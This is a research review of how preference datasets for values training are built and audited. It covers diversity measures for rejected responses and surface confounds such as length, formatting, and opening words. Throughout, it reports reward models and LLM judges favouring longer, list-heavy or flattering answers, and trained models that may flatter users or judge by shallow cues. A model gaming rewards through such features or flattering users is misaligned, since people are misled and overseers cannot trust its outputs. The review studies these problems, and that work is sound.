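*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that tries to stop models from giving nearly the same answer every time, partly by deliberately rejecting typical responses. The method samples many responses to a prompt and scores them with a reward model. It chooses the most unusual response from the high-scoring group and rejects the most typical one from the low-scoring group. The researchers judged how typical a response was by its probability under the model, by how common its words were, or by asking another model.

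One experiment used a prompt that asks for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct named the person Astrid more than 10% of the time. On average over the three attributes, the number of distinct answers was 24.1% of the number of valid descriptions. Ordinary DPO with new responses sampled during training reduced this to 8.5%, while the new method raised it to 54.1%. A separate reward model rated the descriptions about the same in quality.

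Most of the rejected descriptions in this task had nothing wrong with them. Every valid description received the same score, so the high- and low-scoring groups were identical, and a typical description was rejected only for being typical. The researchers added some pairs with invalid outputs to keep the format correct.

The method works because Lanchantin and colleagues want the model to learn the difference between the chosen responses, which are unusual, and the rejected ones, which are common. In a dataset about honesty, the same difference would be a confound. If a model's dishonest answers are mostly flattering, rejecting the most typical one for each prompt would fill the dataset with flattery and leave out the rare blunt lies. The model could also learn to prefer unusual answers, whether or not they are true.

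Common failures are still worth including as rejected responses because users meet them most often. But a model that produces more varied answers has not necessarily learned to avoid more kinds of failure. For example, it could invent a hundred different people and still flatter every user who shows it a business plan.

### The missing experiment

Two searches of papers published since 2025 found no experiment that varies the number of failure types in data about values while keeping the number of pairs fixed. The claim that varied failures teach a value better is therefore inferred from the mathematics and from results in other tasks.

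Failure types are easier to record when a program can identify them. *TOUMAII* (2026), a dataset of 4.5 million pairs for teaching models to use software tools, sorts rejected responses into those with no readable tool call, those that call the wrong functions, and those that call the right functions with the wrong inputs. It also reports the mix of these failures for each model that wrote the rejected responses. Finding out whether variety helps would still require training models on different mixes.

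A direct test for honesty could use two datasets with the same 4,000 prompts and the same honest, chosen response to each. In the first dataset, every rejected response would be a flattering lie. In the second, the rejected responses would be 1,000 flattering lies, 1,000 blunt lies, 1,000 evasive answers and 1,000 answers with invented sources. The same model would write all the responses, and the researchers would match the two rejected sets for length and overall quality.

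They would then test both trained models on a failure that neither dataset contains, such as a true statement that leaves out the one fact the user needs. They would also need to test both on flattery, because the mixed dataset has only a quarter as many examples of it, so the model trained on that dataset might not learn to avoid flattery as well. They would repeat the single-failure condition with each of the other three types, because otherwise an advantage for the mixed dataset might only mean that training against blunt lies improves honesty more than training against flattering ones.

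## How can the diversity of rejected responses be measured?

Diversity among rejected responses can mean that the responses to each prompt differ from one another, or that responses differ across the whole dataset. Both are easy to confuse with the distance between the rejected and chosen responses in a pair.

Two invented datasets show how much these quantities can differ. Each has 100 prompts on unrelated subjects and four rejected responses per prompt. In dataset A, the four rejected responses to a prompt are identical, and each repeats the chosen response with one false figure. In dataset B, every prompt has the same four stock replies: a refusal, an insult, a compliment and a change of subject.

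| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Different rejected responses to one prompt | 1 | 4 |
| Different rejected responses in the whole set | 100 | 4 |
| Distance from the chosen response | Small | Large |

Ecologists make a similar distinction, as Pasarkar and Dieng (2024) explain in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*. Alpha diversity is the variety of species at one site, gamma diversity is the variety in the whole region, and beta diversity is the difference between sites. If each prompt is a site, dataset A has low alpha and high beta diversity, and dataset B has high alpha and no beta diversity.

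Many preference datasets have no alpha diversity to measure. The usual way of turning UltraFeedback into pairs, for example, keeps only one rejected response per prompt.

### Word overlap and distance

The simplest measures count words. N-gram diversity is the number of distinct runs of n words in a set of texts, divided by the total number of runs. Pairwise BLEU is the average overlap in these runs between pairs of texts, so a low value means high diversity. Both take little compute but ignore meaning. "Your café will thrive" and "This business cannot fail" have no words in common but flatter in the same way. "The plan covers rent" and "The plan omits rent" contradict each other but differ by only one word.

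Most newer measures use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. The embedding models that produce these lists are usually trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity.

Mean pairwise distance is the average distance between all pairs of texts. Nearest-neighbour measures use only the distance from each text to its closest match. One of them, Chamfer distance, averages these distances, so near-copies lower it sharply.

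Cluster measures sort the texts into a fixed number of clusters. One of them, cluster inertia, is the sum of the squared distances between each text and the centre of its cluster. It can miss differences between kinds of failure. If a dataset contains four kinds of failure, each repeated in nearly identical wording, and the developer asks for four or more clusters, every text lies close to its centre. The inertia is then almost zero, about the same as for a dataset with only one such failure.

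### The Vendi Score

Spectral measures use the whole table of similarities between texts. The best known was introduced by Friedman and Dieng (2023) in *The Vendi Score*. For n responses, let K be the table of their pairwise similarities, with 1 for each response's similarity to itself. Dividing K by n gives a matrix with eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ, which add up to 1. Each eigenvalue is roughly the share of the set that lies along one independent direction. The score is the exponential of their entropy, which measures how evenly the shares are spread:

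Vendi Score = exp( −Σ λᵢ · log λᵢ )

The result is an effective number. A set with a score of 3 is as diverse as three texts with nothing in common. Pasarkar and Dieng prove that if a set consists of groups of identical texts, and texts from different groups have a similarity of 0, then the nonzero eigenvalues are simply the groups' shares of the set. This makes small examples easy to work out:

- Four wholly dissimilar responses have eigenvalues of 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/4. The entropy is log 4, so the score is 4.
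- Two identical pairs have eigenvalues of 1/2 and 1/2. The entropy is log 2, so the score is 2.
- Three identical responses and one different one have eigenvalues of 3/4 and 1/4. The entropy is 0.562, so the score is about 1.75.

In a fourth case, all four responses differ, but every pair has a similarity of 0.5. The eigenvalues are then 0.625 for what the responses have in common and 0.125 for each of the three directions in which they differ. The entropy is 1.074, so the score is about 2.93.

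| Four responses | Mean distance | Chamfer distance | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wholly dissimilar | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Two identical pairs | 0.67 | 0 | 2 |
| Three identical, one different | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| All pairs with similarity 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.93 |

The mean distance is the same for the last two sets, although one consists mostly of copies and the other has none. Friedman and Dieng also point out that mean distance becomes less sensitive as diversity grows. If a large set of texts is split evenly into unrelated groups, going from two groups to four raises the mean distance from 0.5 to 0.75, and going from four to eight raises it only to 0.875, whereas the Vendi Score doubles both times.

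Applied to a whole dataset, however, the Vendi Score partly measures the variety of the prompts. Dataset A would score 100 because its prompts cover 100 subjects. *Conditional Vendi Score* (Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version that separates this variety from the variety that comes from the model. It uses conditional entropy, which is the joint entropy of prompts and responses minus the entropy of the prompts. Dataset A has 100 distinct combinations of prompt and response for 100 prompts, so its conditional score is 1. Dataset B has 400 combinations, so its conditional score is 4.

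### Many wordings, one failure

Suppose the four responses with pairwise similarity 0.5 all answer the question about the café plan with flattering lies. One praises the location, another the menu, another the owner's energy and another the timing. The Vendi Score is still 2.93, but a model trained to avoid these responses gets examples of only one kind of dishonesty.

The effective number of failure types detects this. If pⱼ is the share of rejected responses with failure type j, then

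effective number of failure types = exp( −Σ pⱼ · log pⱼ )

All four responses have the same label, so the entropy is 0 and the effective number is exp(0), or 1.

Responses that fail in different ways can also get a low diversity score. A flattering lie, a blunt lie, an evasive answer and an answer with an invented source may all use the same words about rent and customers. If every pair has a similarity of 0.9, the Vendi Score is only about 1.42.

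| | Four flattering lies | Four different failures |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of each two responses | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Vendi Score | 2.93 | 1.42 |
| Effective number of failure types | 1 | 4 |

A developer who picked the set with the higher Vendi Score would therefore pick the one with a single failure.

The gap between the two measures can widen as the set grows. With 100 flattering lies, each with a similarity of 0.5 to every other, the Vendi Score rises to about 19, while the effective number of failure types stays at 1.

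Friedman and Dieng give a formula for how the two kinds of variety combine. If responses with different failure types had a similarity of 0, the Vendi Score of the whole set would be the effective number of types multiplied by a weighted geometric mean of the scores within each type. A score of 40 could then come from four equally common failure types with a score of 10 each or from one type with a score of 40, so the total isn't enough to tell which.

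The Vendi Score accepts many definitions of similarity. If a developer sets the similarity of two responses to 1 when they have the same failure type and 0 when they do not, the score equals the effective number of failure types. The problem is the usual choice of similarity, which reflects subject matter and wording more than the kind of failure.

### Labelling the failures

Counting failure types requires defining them first. A developer can start with a written list that defines each type and gives a few borderline examples. The list also needs a rule for responses that fail in two ways, such as a flattering answer that cites an invented source. The labeller could record only the more serious failure or treat the combination as its own type.

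The effective number depends on this list. Splitting "lie" into five equally common kinds raises the number even though the data hasn't changed, so comparing two datasets makes sense only if the labellers used the same list for both.

Labels should come from reading the responses, even if the developer asked a model for a specific failure. A model told to write a blunt lie may write a flattering one. For the same reason, labellers should not see the instruction that produced the response.

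At least two people should then label the same random sample independently. The percentage on which they agree can mislead if one type dominates. If both use the label "flattery" for 90% of responses and "other" for the rest, they would agree 82% of the time even if they assigned the labels at random. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

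If the two labellers actually agree on 88% of responses, κ is 0.06 / 0.18, or 0.33, which is poor even though 88% looks high. Low agreement usually means that the definitions overlap. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites 73% agreement between annotators who judged the quality of responses to general instructions, and naming how a response fails may be harder still.

Labelling errors tend to make a uniform dataset look varied. If every rejected response is a flattering lie, but labellers mistakenly spread 10% of them evenly across three other types, the effective number of types rises from 1 to about 1.5.

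Some labelling errors come from missing knowledge instead of carelessness. For *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026), one author checked whether 750 Wikipedia sentences matched their assigned topics. A sentence about a company called Quickly belonged under "Tea culture", but only a reader who knew that Quickly sells bubble tea would see why. A labeller who doesn't look up a reference may mark a response that cites an invented source as sound. Once the human labels are reliable, a model can label the rest of the dataset, and the developer can check the model's labels against the human ones in the same way.

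The effective number can also hide rare failures. Suppose 97% of rejected responses flatter and three other types make up 1% each. The formula gives 1.18. This formula is one of the Hill numbers, a family that Pasarkar and Dieng describe, which differ in how much weight they give rare types. The Hill number of order 0 counts every type equally and gives 4, while the one of infinite order depends only on the share of the most common type and gives 1.03. Listing each type's share avoids the need to choose between these numbers.

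A useful report on a dataset would give both the effective number of failure types and an embedding-based score such as Vendi, each for single prompts and for the whole set. The number of failure types can also differ between these two levels. If all rejected answers to business questions contain flattery and all rejected answers to medical questions cite made-up sources, the whole set has two failure types, but each prompt has only one. A model trained on this set could learn to avoid flattery only when the subject is business.

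### A benchmark of 21 measures

Su and colleagues collected 21 embedding-based measures and tested whether each responds to three parts of diversity. Variety is the number of categories in a dataset, balance is how evenly the texts are spread across them, and disparity is how much the categories differ. For rejected responses, these would be the number of failure types, how equally common they are, and how much they differ.

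For each part, the researchers built sequences of five datasets in which only that part increased. For example, the number of categories rose from 10 to 50 while balance and disparity stayed fixed. Each dataset had 10,000 items. Some were artificial points, which allowed exact control, and the rest were Wikipedia sentences sorted by topic. The researchers scored each measure by the rank correlation between its values and the correct order, which is 1 for a perfect order and −1 for a reversed one.

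On the artificial points, six measures had an average correlation of at least 0.9 for all three parts, with little variation between repeated runs, but none did on the Wikipedia sentences. The table gives each measure's correlation on those sentences, averaged over the three parts.

| Measure | What it calculates | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Graph Entropy | How evenly each text's distances to the others are spread | 0.88 |
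| Cluster inertia | Squared distances from cluster centres | 0.85 |
| Chamfer distance | Average distance to the nearest neighbour | 0.82 |
| Vendi Score | Effective number of dissimilar texts | 0.77 |

Mean pairwise distance, the most common measure, lost about half its correlation when the researchers moved from artificial points to sentences, and they advise against using it. Disparity was the hardest part of diversity to detect. No measure responded to one part alone, so a higher score can't show whether a dataset has more categories or a more even mix.

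Su and colleagues recommend Graph Entropy when no single part of diversity matters most, with the Vendi Score as second choice. But Graph Entropy has a serious weakness for rejected responses, because it ignores the overall scale of the distances between texts. It divides each text's distance to every other text by the sum of those distances, so multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change the score. Four wholly dissimilar responses therefore get the same score as four with pairwise similarity 0.5, or as four near-copies that are equally far apart. For disparity, Su and colleagues recommend MST Dispersion, the total length of the shortest network that connects all the texts. Across three embedding models, its correlation for disparity averaged 0.70, compared with 0.61 for Graph Entropy.

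The benchmark used topics as its categories, and the audit found that 17.9% of the sampled sentences did not match their topic. A measure that detects a mix of topics, such as chemistry and parliaments, may not detect a mix of behaviors, such as flattery and evasion.

### What the embedding can see

The choice of embedding affects the results at least as much as the choice of formula. When Su and colleagues replaced their main embedding model with one trained on writing style, the measures could no longer detect diversity of topic. Results also varied among models trained on meaning: mean pairwise distance detected balance poorly with one and well with another. With a third, the correlation between Graph Entropy and disparity was 0.50, down from 0.80 with the main model.

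Most of the same researchers also released a software tool with 22 measures, described in *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026). They used it to compare about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. The difference in diversity depended on what the embedding captured. With an embedding of meaning, the two collections had similar Vendi Scores (89.0 for people and 83.8 for models), but with an embedding of style, the human essays scored 3.3 and the models' essays 1.57.

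Neither kind of embedding is designed to distinguish types of failure. An embedding of meaning probably places a flattering lie about a café closer to a blunt lie about the same café than to a flattering lie about a medicine. A developer can test this by comparing responses to different prompts in a sample labelled by failure type. If responses with the same failure type are no more similar than responses with different types, a diversity score based on that embedding is a poor measure of how varied the failures are.

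### Sample size and length

Measures that are sums, such as Graph Entropy, MST Dispersion and the total of all pairwise distances, grow with the number of texts, so their values for 5,000 and 10,000 rejected responses are not comparable. Chamfer distance is an average, but it tends to fall as a set grows because each text is more likely to have a close neighbour.

The Vendi Score can't exceed the number of texts, so a prompt with two rejected responses can score at most 2. With standard cosine similarity, it also can't exceed the number of dimensions in the embedding, which was 384 for the main model in the benchmark. Friedman and Dieng cite a proof that, with n texts, the error in the estimated entropy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving the error takes about four times as many texts. The simplest precaution is to draw several random samples of the same size from each dataset and report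 how much the scores vary.

Counts of failure types also need large enough samples because small ones can miss rare failures. If a failure makes up 2% of the rejected responses, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of missing it. With a sample of 200, the chance is about 2%.

Longer texts score lower on word-based measures such as n-gram diversity because they repeat more of their words. Most embedding models cut off text beyond a maximum length, so if a response gives sound advice for three paragraphs and invents a source in the fourth, its embedding may not reflect the failure. The *emb-diversity* tool can split long texts into pieces, embed each piece and combine the results, though combining them could dilute a brief failure.

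The tool's developers also restricted one test to passages of 201 to 300 characters so that long texts would not distort the scores. They compared samples of 1,000 passages from one source (news) with samples from two, three and four sources. The Vendi Score rose from 90 to 203. Graph Entropy rose only from 6,898.4 to 6,902.2, and it fell slightly when they added the second source. Graph Entropy cannot exceed about 6,907 for 1,000 texts, so even a large change in the data can look negligible.

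The benchmark also used short texts, with sentences of 100 to 300 characters, so its rankings might not hold for chatbot responses of several hundred words. A developer who compares two sets of rejected responses should at least match them for length, because a difference in score may otherwise reflect length alone.

### Do the scores predict what a model learns?

In 2024, Shen and colleagues made an early attempt to link such measurements to training results. They compared four preference datasets by the cosine similarity between the chosen and rejected responses in each pair, the third quantity described above. HH-RLHF had many more pairs with similar responses than UltraFeedback.

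They then called pairs with a similarity below 0.8 "high information" and trained reward models either on these pairs or on a random sample of the same size. Training on the dissimilar pairs often helped a model with 350 million parameters, but made little difference to models with a billion or more. They measured accuracy on held-out pairs, so the result doesn't show whether the models learned the intended values. Dissimilar pairs could also be easier for a reward model because they differ more in length or style.

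The same study found that a dataset's make-up can matter more than its size. Training on 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF gave better results on the safety part of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, than training on 140,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. But the researchers did not measure how varied the rejected responses were, so diversity is only one possible explanation.

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares datasets by a different gap, the difference between the scores an independent reward model gives the two responses in each pair. In UltraFeedback, the labels based on GPT-4's ratings often did not match the reward model's scores. This comparison can reveal doubtful labels, but a set of pairs with large, consistent reward gaps could still contain only one kind of failure.

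Claims that a preference dataset is diverse often rest on less direct evidence. In *ANYPREFER*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) created 58,000 preference pairs for text, images, medical scans and robot control. They plotted samples from their dataset and others in two dimensions and found that theirs covered nearly all the regions the others did, plus some new ones. They also calculated the condition number, which compares how much the data vary in their most and least variable directions, for 500 examples from their dataset and 500 from an earlier one. A lower value indicates a more even spread. Their dataset scored 1,390 and the earlier one 1,561.

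The condition number depends only on the two extremes, and Zhou and colleagues report no margin of error for the 11% difference. Much of the spread could come from the range of subjects. The models trained on the data did improve on many benchmarks, but the researchers did not vary diversity while holding other properties fixed, and they did not test values such as honesty. They also observe that paired chosen and rejected responses often differ only subtly, so the dataset had a wide spread overall but small distances within pairs.

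None of these studies shows that a diversity score predicts which values a model learns. Su and colleagues tested only whether measures ranked datasets correctly, and they leave the effect on trained models to future work. They also warn that a correlation between a diversity score and a model's performance can come from another property of the data.

Researchers could test whether the effective number of failure types or the Vendi Score better predicts how trained models handle an unfamiliar failure. They could extend the two-dataset honesty test from the previous section to perhaps 20 sets of rejected responses, varying the number of failure types and the variety of wording independently.

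## Which surface features separate chosen from rejected responses?

A model can learn the wrong lesson if chosen responses nearly always differ from rejected ones in length, formatting or tone, even when the rejected responses are varied. Researchers have looked for these differences in the datasets and for corresponding preferences in models trained on them. Length was the first feature they studied closely.

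### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, examined three datasets meant to teach helpfulness. WebGPT contains long answers to general questions, labeled by people's choices. Stack contains answers from technical forums, labeled by readers' upvotes. RLCD contains pairs of responses generated from prompts asking for helpful and unhelpful replies. For each dataset, the researchers calculated how often the longer response was the preferred one. They then trained a reward model and measured how closely its scores followed length among eight responses to the same prompt.

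| Dataset | Accuracy of picking the longer response | Accuracy of the reward model | Correlation between length and reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

Length predicts the labels least well in WebGPT, yet the reward model's scores followed length most closely there. The researchers found a likely reason when they sorted the training pairs by the reward model's confidence. The model had low confidence on most pairs. The chosen response was usually the longer one in pairs it ranked confidently and correctly, and the shorter one in pairs it ranked confidently but incorrectly. The model seems to have learned to reward length from a small set of easy pairs.

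Reinforcement learning with these reward models made a 7-billion-parameter Llama model write longer responses. On WebGPT prompts, its average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens. Its rewards also rose, but only 2% of the rise remained when the researchers compared responses of similar length from before and after training. On RLCD, 27% of the rise remained, and on Stack, 53%.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on length:

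reward = 1 − | length / target length − 1 |

For WebGPT, the model trained with this formula beat the original model in 56% of comparisons, and the one trained with the learned reward model beat it in 58%. For RLCD, the formula gave 64% and the learned reward model 63%. Language models judged these comparisons and may favour long answers, but they were not simply picking the longer text. The longest of eight responses from the original model won only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although it was longer on average than the responses of the model trained with the formula.

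Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, examined why LLM judges favor longer answers. GPT-4 wrote answers under different instructions and then judged them against its ordinary answers. Detailed answers won more often than ordinary ones, and ordinary ones more often than concise ones. But an answer repeated three times lost to the original more than half the time, and so did answers padded with unrelated details. They conclude that length affects the judge mostly through the amount of information in a response.

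If so, length is only partly a confound. A developer who teaches honesty wants answers to include the facts a user needs, which often takes more words. But the experiments don't show that people judge the same way. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 chose a long answer and people chose a short one.

### Lists, bold text and emojis

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) counted formatting in four collections of preference pairs. LMSYS-Arena contains users' votes between two chatbots. The AlpacaEval collection contains GPT-4's comparisons of answers from 258 models with reference answers from GPT-4. RLHFlow-Preference combines many open datasets. Each cell gives the figure for chosen responses, then for rejected ones.

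| Dataset | Average words | With bold text | With a list | With an exclamation mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Arena | 192 / 160 | 7.6% / 4.5% | 38.8% / 31.7% | 18.5% / 15.8% |
| AlpacaEval | 325 / 239 | 42.8% / 16.8% | 61.7% / 50.0% | 23.3% / 21.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 198 / 175 | 3.2% / 2.6% | 34.5% / 27.9% | 22.5% / 24.0% |
| RLHFlow-Preference | 167 / 140 | 2.4% / 1.7% | 15.0% / 10.8% | 15.4% / 15.9% |

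In all four, the chosen responses are longer and contain more lists and bold text. This doesn't show that the judges liked the formatting, because stronger models may use more bold text and GPT-4 could have chosen their answers for the content.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of each format by removing it from responses that contained it and leaving the rest of the text unchanged, which gave 200 pairs per format. Counting ties as half, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the original version 89.5% of the time for bold text, 86.75% for emojis, 88.75% for an affirmative tone and 75.75% for lists. A judge that ignored formatting would prefer the original about 50% of the time. Some of the preference may reflect real differences in quality, because a list can make an answer easier to read and removing a link also removes information.

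How often a feature appears in a training set's chosen and rejected responses is a poor guide to what a model trained on it will prefer. The team tested Zephyr, a model trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, by using its probabilities as rewards. Zephyr favoured the version with exclamation marks 72% of the time, though exclamation marks are slightly more common in UltraFeedback's rejected responses. It had no preference about lists (50%), though they are more common in the chosen responses. The paper's own figures do not support its description of Zephyr's preferences as consistent with the training data.

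A controlled experiment gives better evidence that data can cause such a preference. Zhang and colleagues started with 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs, removed every pair containing a list, and added a few pairs in which the chosen response had a list and the rejected one was the same text without the list. They trained a reward model on each mixture.

| Pairs added, as a share of the data | Preference for the version with a list |
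|---|---|
| None | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% |

If the percentages refer to the original 71,600 pairs, adding about 100 pairs produced most of the effect. Bold text needed more. The preference for it rose from 57.5% to 61.0% with 0.14% added and to 88.0% with 0.70% added.

These conditions were unusually favourable to the bias. The rest of the data contained no lists, so no other pair could reduce the weight on lists. The two responses in each added pair also differed only in the list, and the researchers made the test pairs in the same way. A hundred such pairs would probably have less effect in an ordinary dataset, where many good and bad responses contain lists. Still, the experiment shows that a feature can affect a reward model even when it is rare in the dataset. Language models trained with the biased reward models also used more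 lists and bold text, and the increase was largest when the reward model kept scoring new responses during training.

### Five features in rewritten pairs

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) is the widest test of this kind. It covers five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, which here means flattering the user or agreeing too readily.

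For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions. It then rewrote each answer to strengthen the feature, for example by making it longer "but change *nothing* else", and rewrote that version to weaken the feature again. The researchers compared the two rewrites and discarded the original. Any habits GPT-4o introduces when rewriting should then appear in both versions and cancel out.

The questions about length, structure and jargon came from real chatbot conversations. For sycophancy, the team generated questions that state an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they used questions about language research, where a good answer has to be specific. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because those questions required expert knowledge.

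The team calculated two numbers for each feature:

skew = share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with more of the feature

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the model and the human majority prefer different versions

One study tested four reward models, all trained on a public collection of preference pairs called Skywork. The models preferred the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs. This is probably harmless, because people preferred the structured version about as often, and the models disagreed with them on only 12.6% of these pairs. The gap was larger for length and jargon. The models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon in 47.5%, compared with 20.9% for people.

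The reward models chose the flattering version only slightly less often than people did, but they disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of the pairs. Disagreement averaged 39.4% across all five features. Three general models tested as judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Part of the 39.4% is probably noise in the human votes. The paper measures agreement among the three judges by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Agreement on length is 71.9%, which means that only about 16% of the votes were unanimous. Three judges choosing at random between two responses would be unanimous 25% of the time, although the judges here could also declare a tie, which makes unanimity rarer. Even a model with excellent judgement would often disagree with a majority this narrow.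 The judges agreed much more often on vagueness, where about 57% of the votes were unanimous.

The rewrites also isolate each feature less well than the instructions suggest. In the paper's example for length, the short answer says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one also mentions 30 minutes of daily activity, resistance training and cortisol, so it has more information and jargon as well as more words. The appendix also prints the instruction for removing flattery in place of the one for removing structure, probably by mistake.

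### From training data to preference

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. When only one response in a pair was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

They also correlated the differences in each feature with the preferences on the rewritten pairs. Across the five features, the average correlation was −0.12 for people, which indicates a mild dislike, and +0.36 for a reward model, which tended to score responses higher when they had more of these features. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that training turned a slight imbalance into a strong preference, as seems to have happened with length in the WebGPT reward model. But all four of their reward models were trained on Skywork, so the study doesn't compare them with models trained on more balanced data. Some of the preference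 could come from the language models that the reward models started from.

To test whether different data would change the preference, they took Skywork pairs in which neither response had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, and kept the original label. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature and trained the reward models further on them. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

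| Feature | Change in preference for the feature (points) | Change in disagreement with people (points) | 95% interval for the change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The models' preference for all five features fell, but their agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon, so the average depends almost entirely on those two. The models had no excess preference for structure or sycophancy to begin with, and their disagreement with people on these features may have risen, though 100 pairs per feature are too few to tell.

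### How much the opening reveals

The opening words of a response can also separate chosen from rejected responses. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut off the end of every chosen and rejected response, trained reward models on what was left, and measured the models' accuracy on RewardBench.

| Share of each response kept | Trained on Skywork | Trained on an RLHFlow dataset |
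|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75.85% | 65.96% |
| 50% | 75.88% | 72.16% |
| 40% | 76.35% | 69.71% |
| 33% | | 62.44% |
| 25% | 69.92% | |

In one study, a reward model trained on only the first 40% of each response performed at least as well as one trained on the full text. The same study found that DPO changes a model's word choices most at the start of a response and less as it continues.

An opening can contain the value itself. In the paper's example, a user asks whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, and each response answers in the first sentence. Refusals also usually begin with the refusal. But an opening can also contain a cheerful "Sure!" or a particular model's usual first words, and these results don't distinguish between these cases. They also don't rule out length as a clue, since 40% of a longer response is still longer than 40% of a shorter one. Cutting every response after the same number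 of words would remove it.

The result is worrying for values training either way. A model that has learned to judge responses by their openings would miss a source invented in the fourth paragraph of a response that begins honestly. Qi and colleagues warn that training on truncated responses may improve benchmark scores while moving a model further from what people value.

### Predicting the label from surface features alone

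A developer can begin auditing a dataset without a language model. For each pair, a program counts features such as words, list items and exclamation marks in both responses and subtracts one set of counts from the other. The developer trains a simple classifier to predict the chosen response from these differences, then tests it on prompts it has not seen. Accuracy near 50% means the counted features barely predict the label, while accuracy of 85% means a model could fit most of the labels without learning the intended value.

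High accuracy is only a warning sign of a confound, as with the classifier in *More is Less*, because some surface features follow from the value itself. For example, a refusal needs fewer words than harmful instructions, and no one could make the two equally long without padding the refusal.

A reward model can favor longer responses even when length predicts the labels poorly. Picking the longer response matched only 55.7% of the WebGPT labels, yet the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues also balanced the RLCD pairs by removing examples until, for each size of length difference, the chosen response was longer as often as it was shorter. Picking the longer response then does no better than chance, so this check would not reveal a length bias. But the correlation between length and reward only fell from 0.67 to 0.62. One possible explanation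 is the leakage described earlier, in which length differences correlate with value differences across pairs.

The classifier is also limited to the features that the developer thought to count. Length, for example, would have revealed little about the POVID pairs, although a reward model could rank nearly all of them without seeing the images. A developer can run a similar test by training a language model on the responses without something it would need to judge them properly, such as the user's question. However, a response often reveals the question, which weakens this test. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) found that including the prompt did not help them predict labels from embeddings. They suspect this is because answers tend to restate the important details.

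### Regressing rewards on values and surface features

The next check examines a trained reward model. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, used one that OpenAssistant, an open-source project, had trained on HH-RLHF and three other datasets. They had GPT-4 Turbo mark each of the dataset's responses for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the target values. The other 17, which include eloquence and positive sentiment, were "spoiler features" that the reward model might have learned by accident. They then fitted the equation

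reward = α + β₁ · f₁ + β₂ · f₂ + … + error

Each f is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if it does not. The constant α differs from prompt to prompt, so the equation compares responses to the same prompt. Each β, which Revel and colleagues call the feature imprint, estimates how many points the feature adds to the reward when the other marked features stay the same.

The imprint of harmlessness was 2.09, compared with −0.85 in an earlier version of the reward model that had not trained on HH-RLHF. Rewards ranged from −8.5 to 6.2. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training on HH-RLHF thus appears to have taught this model to reward harmlessness and depend less on eloquence.

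To test tone more directly, the team had another model, Mistral 7B, reword a random 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning. They analysed only the pairs whose marks for helpfulness and harmlessness stayed the same. The share of pairs that the reward model ranked as people had fell from 74% to 71%. Of the five features they tracked, only positive sentiment had a statistically significant effect. When the chosen response became less positive, the odds of a new error rose by a factor of 1.13, and when the rejected response became more positive, they rose by 1.12. (For the second figure the paper's text mentions the chosen response, but its notation refers to the rejected one.)

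These effects are small. The 1% sample contains only about 1,600 pairs, and some of the new errors could arise because Mistral's prose differs from the reward model's training text.

The regression can miss a confound in several ways. GPT-4 Turbo saw no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of the pairs, so these values can't explain which response was chosen in most of the data. Other models also labelled some pairs differently. And if two features nearly always occur together, the regression can't separate their effects. Revel and colleagues followed the usual practice of dropping a feature when the others explain more than 80% of its variation. This rule could remove a surface feature that almost always accompanies honesty, which is the worst kind of confound.

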